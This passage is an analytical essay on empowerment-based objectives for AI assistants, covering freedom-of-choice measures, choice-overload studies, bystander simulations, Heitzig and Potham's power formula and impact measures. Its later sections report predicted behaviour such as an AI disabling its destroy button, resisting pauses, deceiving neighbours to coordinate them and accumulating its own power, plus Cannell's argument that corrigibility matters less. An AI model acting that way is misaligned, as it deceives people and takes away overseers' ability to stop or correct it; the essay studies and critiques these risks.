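On Kreps's account, options matter because of the preferences they may serve. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked instead how much freedom a menu offers, and started from three conditions that sound harmless:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
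- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Under these conditions, the only way to rank menus is by their number of options. Suppose the woman can visit her sister by bus, taxi or train. By the first condition, a menu with only the bus ranks equal to a menu with only the taxi. By the third condition, adding the train to both keeps them equal, so "bus or train" ranks equal to "taxi or train". Repeating this step shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. By the second condition, "bus or taxi" ranks above "bus". Adding the train to both preserves that order, so three options rank above two. The same reasoning works for menus of any size.

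When the result of every action is certain, empowerment ranks menus the same way, so it inherits the problems of the three conditions. An evening the woman has to spend with her sister and one she has to spend locked in a cellar both score 0 bits. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts another problem, which Pattanaik and Xu noticed themselves. If someone can already travel in a blue car, adding a red car raises the count as much as adding a train. Pattanaik and Xu later introduced separate measures of how similar two options are, while *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* counts only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the person. Both repairs require judging which differences matter.

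Amartya Sen argued that counting options is a poor way to measure freedom because three dreadful options don't give someone as much freedom as three excellent ones. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, considers the narrower case of adding an option that every rational person would rank below those already available. It is hard to see how such an option could make the choice more valuable for its own sake.

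An assistant that tries to provide as many options as possible on a limited budget may add mostly bad ones, because bad options are often cheaper. If a good outing costs £100 to arrange and a pointless one costs £10, a budget of £200 buys two good outings or twenty pointless ones, and an assistant that counts outings will choose the pointless ones. A defender of empowerment could reply that the assistant doesn't need to know which options are good, since a large enough collection will contain some. This would be reasonable if options came at random, but here the assistant chooses which ones to add.

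The quality of the options can't be the only thing that matters, though. Sen also observed that a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Similarly, the woman may spend every evening at home and still care a great deal whether the front door is locked. An assistant would miss this if it looked only at her favourite option, but not if it counted her options. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* discusses ways of combining the number of options with their value to the person.

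### When more choice leaves people worse off

Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?*, first published in 1982, argues that an unwanted option can do harm. He rejects the view, summarised in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that an extra option benefits those who want it and can't hurt those who don't, because nobody has to take it.

Dworkin points out that choosing takes time and effort and makes people responsible for the result. One of his examples, discussed in course notes from Pomona College, is prenatal testing. Once doctors can detect Down's syndrome in a fetus and the law permits abortion, having a child with the condition becomes more of a choice. Parents who would never consider an abortion can decline the option, but they can't go back to a time when nobody could ask them why.

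Being able to reverse a decision can also make people less satisfied with their choice, and Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people foresee this. They taught photography to 64 Harvard students, who each printed two of their own pictures and had to give one up. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while the others learned that the rejected print was leaving for England immediately. Students asked to predict their feelings expected the chance to swap to make no difference. But among those who lived with their choice, students who couldn't swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could. The difference seemed to persist about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, though the evidence for it was slightly weaker by then.

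The students in this experiment knew in advance whether their choice would be final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, only the students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. In a third study, most people who read a description of this experiment said they would rather be in the group that could exchange posters.

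Gilbert and Ebert explain that people look for the good in an outcome when they can't change it, but otherwise keep inspecting it. They cite the psychologist David Myers's suggestion that easier divorce may have reduced satisfaction with marriage for a similar reason. The experiments support a much more modest claim, because each comparison of real choices involved fewer than 30 people and the stakes were a photograph or a poster. They also provide little evidence about bad mistakes, which are the main reason to want a way out. One student in the photography course asked to swap her print, and the researchers left her out of the analysis.

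Even if the effect is large in ordinary life, it counts against maximising happiness as well as against empowerment. An assistant that maximised reported satisfaction could take away the woman's option of leaving a care home, knowing that she would probably make the best of staying. Most people would want her to decide for herself whether to give up that option.

The best-known evidence against large menus is a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. The large display attracted 60 per cent of passing customers, compared with 40 per cent for the small one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. That is about 2 sales per hundred passing customers with 24 jams and 12 with 6.

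Later research doesn't support a general rule that more choice puts people off. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 studies and found an average effect close to zero, with harm in some studies and benefits in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) proposed that the difference depends on how difficult the decision is, how complex the set of options is, how sure people are of their preferences, and whether they need to choose or are only browsing. Having no choice at all can also be unpleasant. Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) describes an experiment in which people who ate a chocolate the experimenter had picked were much less satisfied than people who had picked their own.

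An assistant could avoid much of this burden by the way it presents options. It could offer the woman three holidays and mention that it has a longer list, so she can ask to see the rest or let the assistant narrow them down. This addresses the problem in the jam study better than the one Dworkin raises, because a shortlist makes choosing easier but leaves her just as responsible for her choice. The assistant would also have to decide which three holidays to offer, and it can't do that by counting options.

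### Do the repairs bring preferences back?

Designers can answer most of these objections by adding something to the objective, and each addition requires the assistant to learn more about the woman.

| Problem | Possible repair | What the assistant has to know |
|---|---|---|
| It never lets her spend | Use learned values for the near future | What she enjoys, and how much of it a bit of empowerment is worth |
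| It resists her commitments | Step aside once she has decided | Which decisions are settled and free from pressure |
| It changes her character | Require her to stay the same person | Which of her traits matter most |
| It adds pointless or burdensome options | Count only the options that matter | Which differences she cares about, and which choices she would rather not face |

The AI could learn some of this by asking. If the designers told it to carry out her explicit decisions, it would send the cheque to her grandson without working out why she wanted to. But it would also send one to the fraudster unless it could recognise a decision that isn't really hers. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone can't show which decisions are really hers, so the designers would have to build in assumptions about when a person's choice expresses what she wants.

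The mixed proposal also brings back the problem of defining what is good for a person. If T is one year, the learned model needs an account of wellbeing to choose between the quiet year at home and the year spent on the book. Empowerment affects the comparison only through what she can do afterwards.

The assistant needs less detail for later years, but it still has to compare different kinds of option. Suppose one flat gives the woman 8 units of mobility and 2 of company, and another gives her 2 and 8. A measure that multiplies the two scores gives both flats 16. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) criticises a measure by Yongsheng Xu for treating all dimensions of a person's life as equally important in this way, even when they matter differently to that person. If the woman cares much more about company, the second flat gives her more of the freedom she has reason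 to want. An assistant that gave company more weight would be using her preference, but that preference is broad and fairly stable, and the assistant could learn it by asking her.

Byrnes suspects that once the other parts of the objective are good enough, the empowerment part will be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that aimed for people to flourish could work out that they usually need options. Cannell again replies that models of people's values become unreliable over time. Both points can be true of the same assistant, which might know enough about the woman to book the party but too little to decide where she should live in ten years. But some of her wants are much more stable than others, so no single value of T suits them all.

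## Whose empowerment should count, and should it be maximised or only protected?

The woman's building has one minibus that takes wheelchairs, and twelve residents share it. An assistant that widens her options has a reason to reserve her a seat every day, because she might want to go out and she loses nothing if she doesn't use it. The widower across the landing can then no longer get to his chess club. His loss doesn't affect what the assistant does, because its objective doesn't include him.

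### When helping one person costs another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often such losses occur in small simulated worlds. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest route to a goal square and get a new goal each time they arrive. The researchers trained the assistant to help the user, and examined the effect on the bystander only after training.

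To measure the bystander's empowerment, they simulated each first move it could make, followed by random moves from everyone, and estimated how much that first move affected its position three steps later. They added up these estimates over a whole run. If the total was lower than when the assistant acted at random, they called the difference disempowerment.

They gave the assistant four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each, and two objectives. One objective was the user's empowerment and the other was getting the user to its goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up disempowered:

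| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Because any shortfall counts, an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50 per cent. Most of these figures are therefore weak evidence that assistants tend to harm bystanders. The exception is the 96 per cent result, where the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander. The researchers suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's options. That assumption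 protected the bystander, since neither objective gave its interests any weight.

The comparison with a random assistant also doesn't distinguish between harming the bystander and failing to help it. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go that way. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counts as disempowered, even though the trained assistant only failed to free it. Most people would judge an assistant that blocks the widower's door more harshly than one that doesn't repair it.

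The researchers tried one remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts where agents had to pick up a key before reaching their goals. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Switching to the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and had no clear effect in the others, but the user reached its goals less often as a result. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which would be hard in a building of twelve flats.

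Sometimes what the user does with her new options endangers others. Suppose the woman's eyesight is failing and she asks the assistant to get her old car repaired. The car would double the number of places she can go, but her driving would endanger a child who plays in the street. An assistant that counts only her options would have the car repaired. Adding the child's options to the objective helps only if the assistant also predicts how the woman will drive, which requires a model of her behaviour as well as a list of where she could go.

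### From one person's goals to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an AI whose actions affect many people, and it includes such a model. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they revised the objective and derived most of it from axioms. The calculation starts with one goal of one person.

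A goal here is a set of situations, such as all those in which the woman is in the garden. Her *goal-attainment capability*, C, is 1 if she is already there. Otherwise it is a discount factor times the average value of C one step later, given how she would act if she had this goal, how other people are likely to act, and how the AI acts. C is therefore the discounted probability that she gets there. If the trip takes two steps and succeeds nine times in ten, and the discount factor is 0.99, then C is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88. Unlike channel capacity, C accounts for the chance that she takes a wrong turn.

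Her individual power, I, combines all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The exponent ζ rewards reliability because it is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, her chance C of reaching any given outcome is one half. With ζ = 2, she scores log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

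The third step combines everyone's power into a single score for the present moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. The axioms allow any ξ above 0, and the 2025 version uses 1. At that value, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals, so people with few goals dominate the sum.

| Sure goals of the woman and the widower | Sum | P | Their bits simply added |
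|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 4 |
| 1,000 and 2 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 10.97 |

When the widower has only two goals left, the sum is always more than a half and P is always less than 1, so no gain to the woman can make up for his loss. The remedy in the bystander experiments is to add bits, as in the last column. This scores the first two arrangements equally and the third much higher.

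An AI could impose a smaller loss on one person if others gained enough. When people have many options, it could take one from the widower if it gave at least two to someone with as many options as he has, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

The protection also weakens as more people gain. Suppose three residents can each choose between two goals, which makes the sum 1.5. If the AI leaves one resident with a single goal and gives the other two five goals each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4, and the score improves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that gains to n others who also start with two goals can never justify taking away a person's last choice as long as n is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this protects a person only when one other person gains. To protect someone when a million others gain, the designers would have to set ξ to 20.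 A person with four sure goals would then weigh as much in the sum as 87 people with five, and the AI would have little reason to help anyone but the worst off.

### The long term, and soft maximisation

The fourth step covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

For each future moment t, the AI calculates 2^(−ηPₜ), which is larger when people have less power. It discounts these amounts and adds them up, and E averages over the futures the AI thinks possible. The parameter η penalises unevenness over time. With η at 1 and no discounting, a score of 1 at two successive moments gives ½ + ½, or 1, while a score of 2 followed by 0 gives ¼ + 1, or 1.25. The second sequence is worse, though its average score is the same. The parameter ρ similarly penalises uncertainty.

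An AI that always chose the action with the highest expected score would be exposed to Goodhart's law, and Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. In the last step, the AI therefore picks its action at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term score it expects after that action. If equal shares score 1 and unequal shares 0.68, the AI chooses equal shares about 75 per cent of the time when β is 5 and 99 per cent of the time when β is 20.

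This softness protects people from small errors in the measure but does little against large ones. If the measure overrates a harmful action by 3 bits and β is 5, the odds of the AI choosing it rise by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. Lowering β reduces that factor, but also makes the AI choose worse actions more often when the measure is right.

### What the axioms settle

The derivation resembles Pattanaik and Xu's, in which a few mild conditions forced a way of ranking menus. Here they force more at some steps than at others:

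| Step | Main conditions | What follows | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Better prospects at the next step mean more capability | Some increasing function of an average over next steps | The plain discounted probability |
| Individual power | Unreachable goals add nothing, reliability is good, equal delays change no ranking, and power in unrelated parts of life adds up | The logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | Setting ζ to 2 |
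| Power across people | Everyone counts alike, an extra all-powerful person changes nothing, and moving power from the stronger to the weaker is good | The formula for P, with ξ above 0 | The size of ξ |
| Time and uncertainty | Power is better sooner, and equal delays change no ranking | One of three types of formula at each stage | The types that penalise unevenness and risk, and their parameters |

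The axioms therefore leave several moral decisions to designers, and some of the axioms are themselves moral decisions. If everyone counts equally, for example, the woman's assistant owes her no more than it owes the widower, even though her family bought it for her. That impartiality might suit an AI that runs a city, but it would be as odd in a personal assistant as in a daughter.

The formula for P also causes problems when the population changes. Every person adds something to the sum, so a third resident with four sure goals lowers the score from 1 to 0.42, even if nobody else loses anything. An AI that could influence births would have a reason to prevent them. If the dead were dropped from the sum, the widower's death would raise the score from 1 to 2, so the designers have to keep them in it with 0 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that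 population ethics is likely to cause trouble in very large settings, but its axioms don't resolve the problem.

Cannell leaves the question of who counts even more open. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he asks whether an AI would also empower aliens, animals, dead people and fictional beings, and answers "maybe yes". He expects this to depend on how broadly the AI recognises agents. He also says that an AI that empowers only a narrow group of people might seek to end reproduction, and thinks a broader target would avoid this. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, broadening the target to everyone alive doesn't help, because a new person lowers the score.

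### How such an AI would behave

Some of the behaviour that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives would make for a better assistant than one that maximises channel capacity. For example, the assistant wouldn't offer endless menus. If a person picks the right option from k alternatives with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where b measures how reliably she chooses, the menu that scores highest on the paper's measure has about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With b and ζ both at 2, that is about six. She would then get what she wanted only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent from a menu of two, so someone who hates making mistakes might prefer the shorter menu.

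The AI also checks orders that might be mistakes. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and her discount factor is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, her capability of getting what she wants is 0.89. It rises to 0.96 if the AI asks for confirmation once, and falls slightly if it asks twice, because of the delay. So the AI asks once and then obeys. The proof assumes that the AI has committed in advance to obeying after a fixed number of confirmations, and that it cares only about her power at that moment. Under those assumptions, the result seems to answer the complaint that an empowering AI would never let her spend her money. It doesn't show what a patient AI would do about the cheque to her grandson without that commitment.

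An AI that can make binding commitments would generally make them, because people plan better when they know how it will respond. A button labelled "call my daughter" is useful only if pressing it always calls her. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to divide resources equally unless power grows very steeply with resources. They offer these two expectations as hypotheses, without a full proof.

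They also expect the AI to be reluctant to provide the means of harming others. In the example of the woman's car, suppose that she and the child each have four sure goals, that repairing the car would double hers, and that a fatal accident would leave the child with 0 bits. Without the car, the sum is 0.5. With it, the sum is 0.375 if all goes well and 1.125 if she kills the child. For a single moment, with ξ, η and ρ set to 1, the AI repairs the car unless the chance of her killing the child is above one in six. If each of them has 1,000 sure goals instead, the limit is about one in 2,000. This limit therefore depends on how finely somebody has divided up the goals, which has nothing to do with how dangerously she drives.

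Other predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them coordinate. For example, if the widower and the woman would each keep the stairwell clear only when they thought the other was doing so, the AI has a reason to tell each of them that the other is. The AI might also become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to. If it does research and shares all its findings, but only it can understand them, it gains more power than the people do.

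The predictions about the AI's off switch matter most for safety. Suppose the AI can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. Under most of the conditions analysed, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects to spend too much time paused or considers its help too valuable. In an appendix example where the AI's help is worth 10 bits, it keeps the pause button working only if it expects to be paused less than about one-eleventh of the time.

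That example doesn't follow from the paper's formula, because the appendix raises the number of bits to a negative power instead of raising 2 to minus the number of bits. With the correct formula, and ξ and η at 1, the limit is about a thousandth of the time. If the help were worth 2 bits, the limit would be a third, and at 1 bit there would be no limit. The AI tolerates less interruption the more useful it believes itself to be, and this effect is much stronger when calculated correctly.

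The only experimental evidence for the whole design is one small simulation in the 2025 paper. A robot and a person shared a grid, and a locked door blocked the person's way. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. Because it included only one person, the simulation couldn't test how the objective divides power between people. The revised paper contains no experiments, but a later paper on larger settings is planned.

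### What the AI has to be told

Heitzig and Potham want an AI that neither knows nor guesses anyone's actual goals. But it still needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave if they had each one.

The list of goals can distort the result. If it has fifty entries for different teas and one for seeing her sister, an AI that stocks the kitchen adds more to the woman's score than one that arranges the visit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recognises this problem and suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the separate list, but the designers of the world model must then decide how finely to divide states, and the same distortion could return if they count each tea as a different state. The paper also suggests drawing the goals from what a language model has learned about people in general. This needs no data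 about the woman herself, but it does rely on a great deal of data about what people want.

The model of behaviour is just as important. If the AI wrongly assumes that she can use an online banking menu, it will overestimate her capability and have no reason to ring the bank for her. An AI that learns its own model could also drift towards a convenient one, in which people are already powerful. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask others to look for such failures.

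One proposed compromise is for the AI to start by weighting all possible goals equally, then give more weight to those the woman turns out to have. If it learned quickly, it would become an ordinary assistant that serves her preferences, but if it learned slowly, it would mostly protect her options. For a personal assistant, this seems better than deliberately ignoring her preferences, since there is no benefit in counting fifty teas equally once she has said she drinks only one.

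### Naming the freedoms that matter

Designers could instead specify which freedoms matter and count only those. In the *capability approach*, which grew out of the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, a person's life goes well to the extent that they are really able to do and be certain valuable things, such as being healthy or taking part in the life of a community. This approach would give weight to the ability to get to the chess club, because company matters to people, and little weight to the fifty teas.

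*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies the approach to AI. It sets out two necessary conditions for an AI system to treat the people it affects in a morally permissible way, and two sufficient conditions for it to benefit them meaningfully. The necessary conditions cover everyone the system affects, so they protect the widower as well as the woman. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the aim is to build systems that advance the individual's goals rather than a company's.

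London and Heidari also name wrongs that a system could commit while helping someone: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. This is the clearest contrast with Heitzig and Potham, whose AI may deceive people whenever that raises the total. For London and Heidari, deceiving the two neighbours about the stairwell is a moral failure even if both end up with more options.

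Heitzig and Potham object that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply such concepts, and that people find it hard to agree on a list of basic capabilities. The first objection is somewhat weaker now, because language models handle words like "coercion" fairly well in ordinary cases, though harder optimisation could still push them into strange cases. The second also applies to their own proposal, because someone has to draw up a list either way. A list of a dozen freedoms is easier for the residents to read and dispute than a list of the thousands of states in a world model.

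### Limiting the AI instead

Designers who distrust every such list could give the assistant an ordinary task, such as clearing the hall, and use *impact measures* to penalise it for side effects.

*Relative reachability*, a proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would have been in some baseline, such as one where it had done nothing:

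penalty = average over situations of max(0, baseline reachability − actual reachability)

The assistant gets a penalty if it clears the hall by burning the woman's old suitcase, because every situation that includes the suitcase becomes unreachable. It gets almost no penalty for putting the suitcase in the attic.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and measures how an action changes its ability to achieve them:

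penalty = average over extra goals of |ability after the action − ability after doing nothing|

The penalty applies to gains in the assistant's power as well as losses. Suppose learning the woman's bank PIN raises the assistant's chance of being able to empty her account from 0 to 0.9, and leaves its chances of achieving nine other extra goals unchanged. The average change is 0.09, and the designers subtract some multiple of this from the assistant's reward. This discourages the assistant from collecting powers it doesn't need, but also from learning the PIN when she wants it to pay her bills.

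Both measures concern what the AI could bring about, which can stay the same even as people lose control. Suppose the assistant takes over the lock on the building's front door and opens it for an hour every morning. The street is still reachable, and the assistant can reverse the arrangement at any time, but the widower no longer decides when he goes out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that a measure based on reachability can miss such a loss, while one based on the bystander's own empowerment would detect it.

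A third possibility is to penalise the AI's own empowerment directly. A blanket penalty would make the AI useless, since an assistant that can't influence the heating can't warm the house. The designers would have to decide in advance which powers the task requires and penalise only the others. Bits are also a poor measure of danger. A button that would send all the woman's savings to a stranger gives the assistant only 1 bit, while a thermostat with 32 settings gives it 5.

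The human measure can also serve as a limit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could pursue whatever its user wants, provided that people's long-term power doesn't fall below what it would be if everyone kept their present power forever. Under this rule, the assistant could book the woman a seat on the minibus when she wants one but couldn't reserve the widower's seat for the whole year. It would have no reason to make her more ambitious or fill the house with useless switches, because it gains nothing by raising the score above the limit.

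The rule could still forbid the party for her sister. It may also be impossible to follow, because a woman of eighty is likely to lose options each year whatever anyone does. One answer is to compare her options with those she would have had without the assistant, and to let her waive their protection. The neighbours' options would stay protected unless they waived protection too. This difference in treatment is justified because she asked for the party and they didn't, but the assistant then has to recognise a sincere request.

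I think these measures are better used to protect people's power than to maximise it. An error in the measure does less damage when the AI only has to keep the score above a threshold than when it searches for the highest score, though a capable AI could still find harmful actions that satisfy a faulty threshold. Protection also makes the choice of baseline more important, because the bystander behind the box had less power than with a random assistant, but no less than with no assistant.

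### The helper's own power

Cannell concedes that even an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would. He thinks it would probably do best to focus on improving itself early on. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he calls the resemblance to a selfish AI "probably bad news for alignment", because people may be unable to tell the two apart by what they do or say.

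Watching an AI provides evidence about its goals only if different goals would lead it to act differently. Suppose its overseers think there is an even chance that it is selfish, and that a selfish AI and an unselfish one would both spend ten years building data centres and treating people well. After those ten years, the overseers should still think the chance is even. Seeing an AI disable its off switch may not reveal its goals either. Heitzig and Potham's AI may disable its destroy button because it expects to be useful, while a selfish AI would disable it to survive.

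Cannell suggests several ways to find out sooner whether an AI is altruistic or selfish. Overseers could examine its internal workings, try to prove what its goals are, or test it in a closed simulation where its long-run behaviour can be seen early. He also expects an altruistic AI to support moving human minds into computers and giving them more capacity, and a selfish one not to. But by the time that test became available, a selfish AI might be too powerful for anyone to act on the result. Simulation tests are more useful because they can be run earlier, provided the AI can't tell it is in a simulation.

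He sees less need for *corrigibility*, which means letting people correct or stop an AI. He argues that it is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right objective, and would be unnecessary if human empowerment were enough as an objective. But overseers who can't tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one don't know whether their AI started with the right objective, so they have good reason to keep the ability to stop it.

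Limiting the AI's own power would make its early behaviour more informative. If the designers forbid it to acquire more money, computers or access than its tasks require, an AI that does so anyway is faulty, whatever its motive. The woman's family could apply the same rule by giving the assistant access to the account used to pay the bills and treating any attempt to reach her savings as a reason to switch it off. A patient, selfish AI could obey the rule for as long as someone was checking, so the family would also need to prevent it from controlling the off switch or the means they use to check on it.
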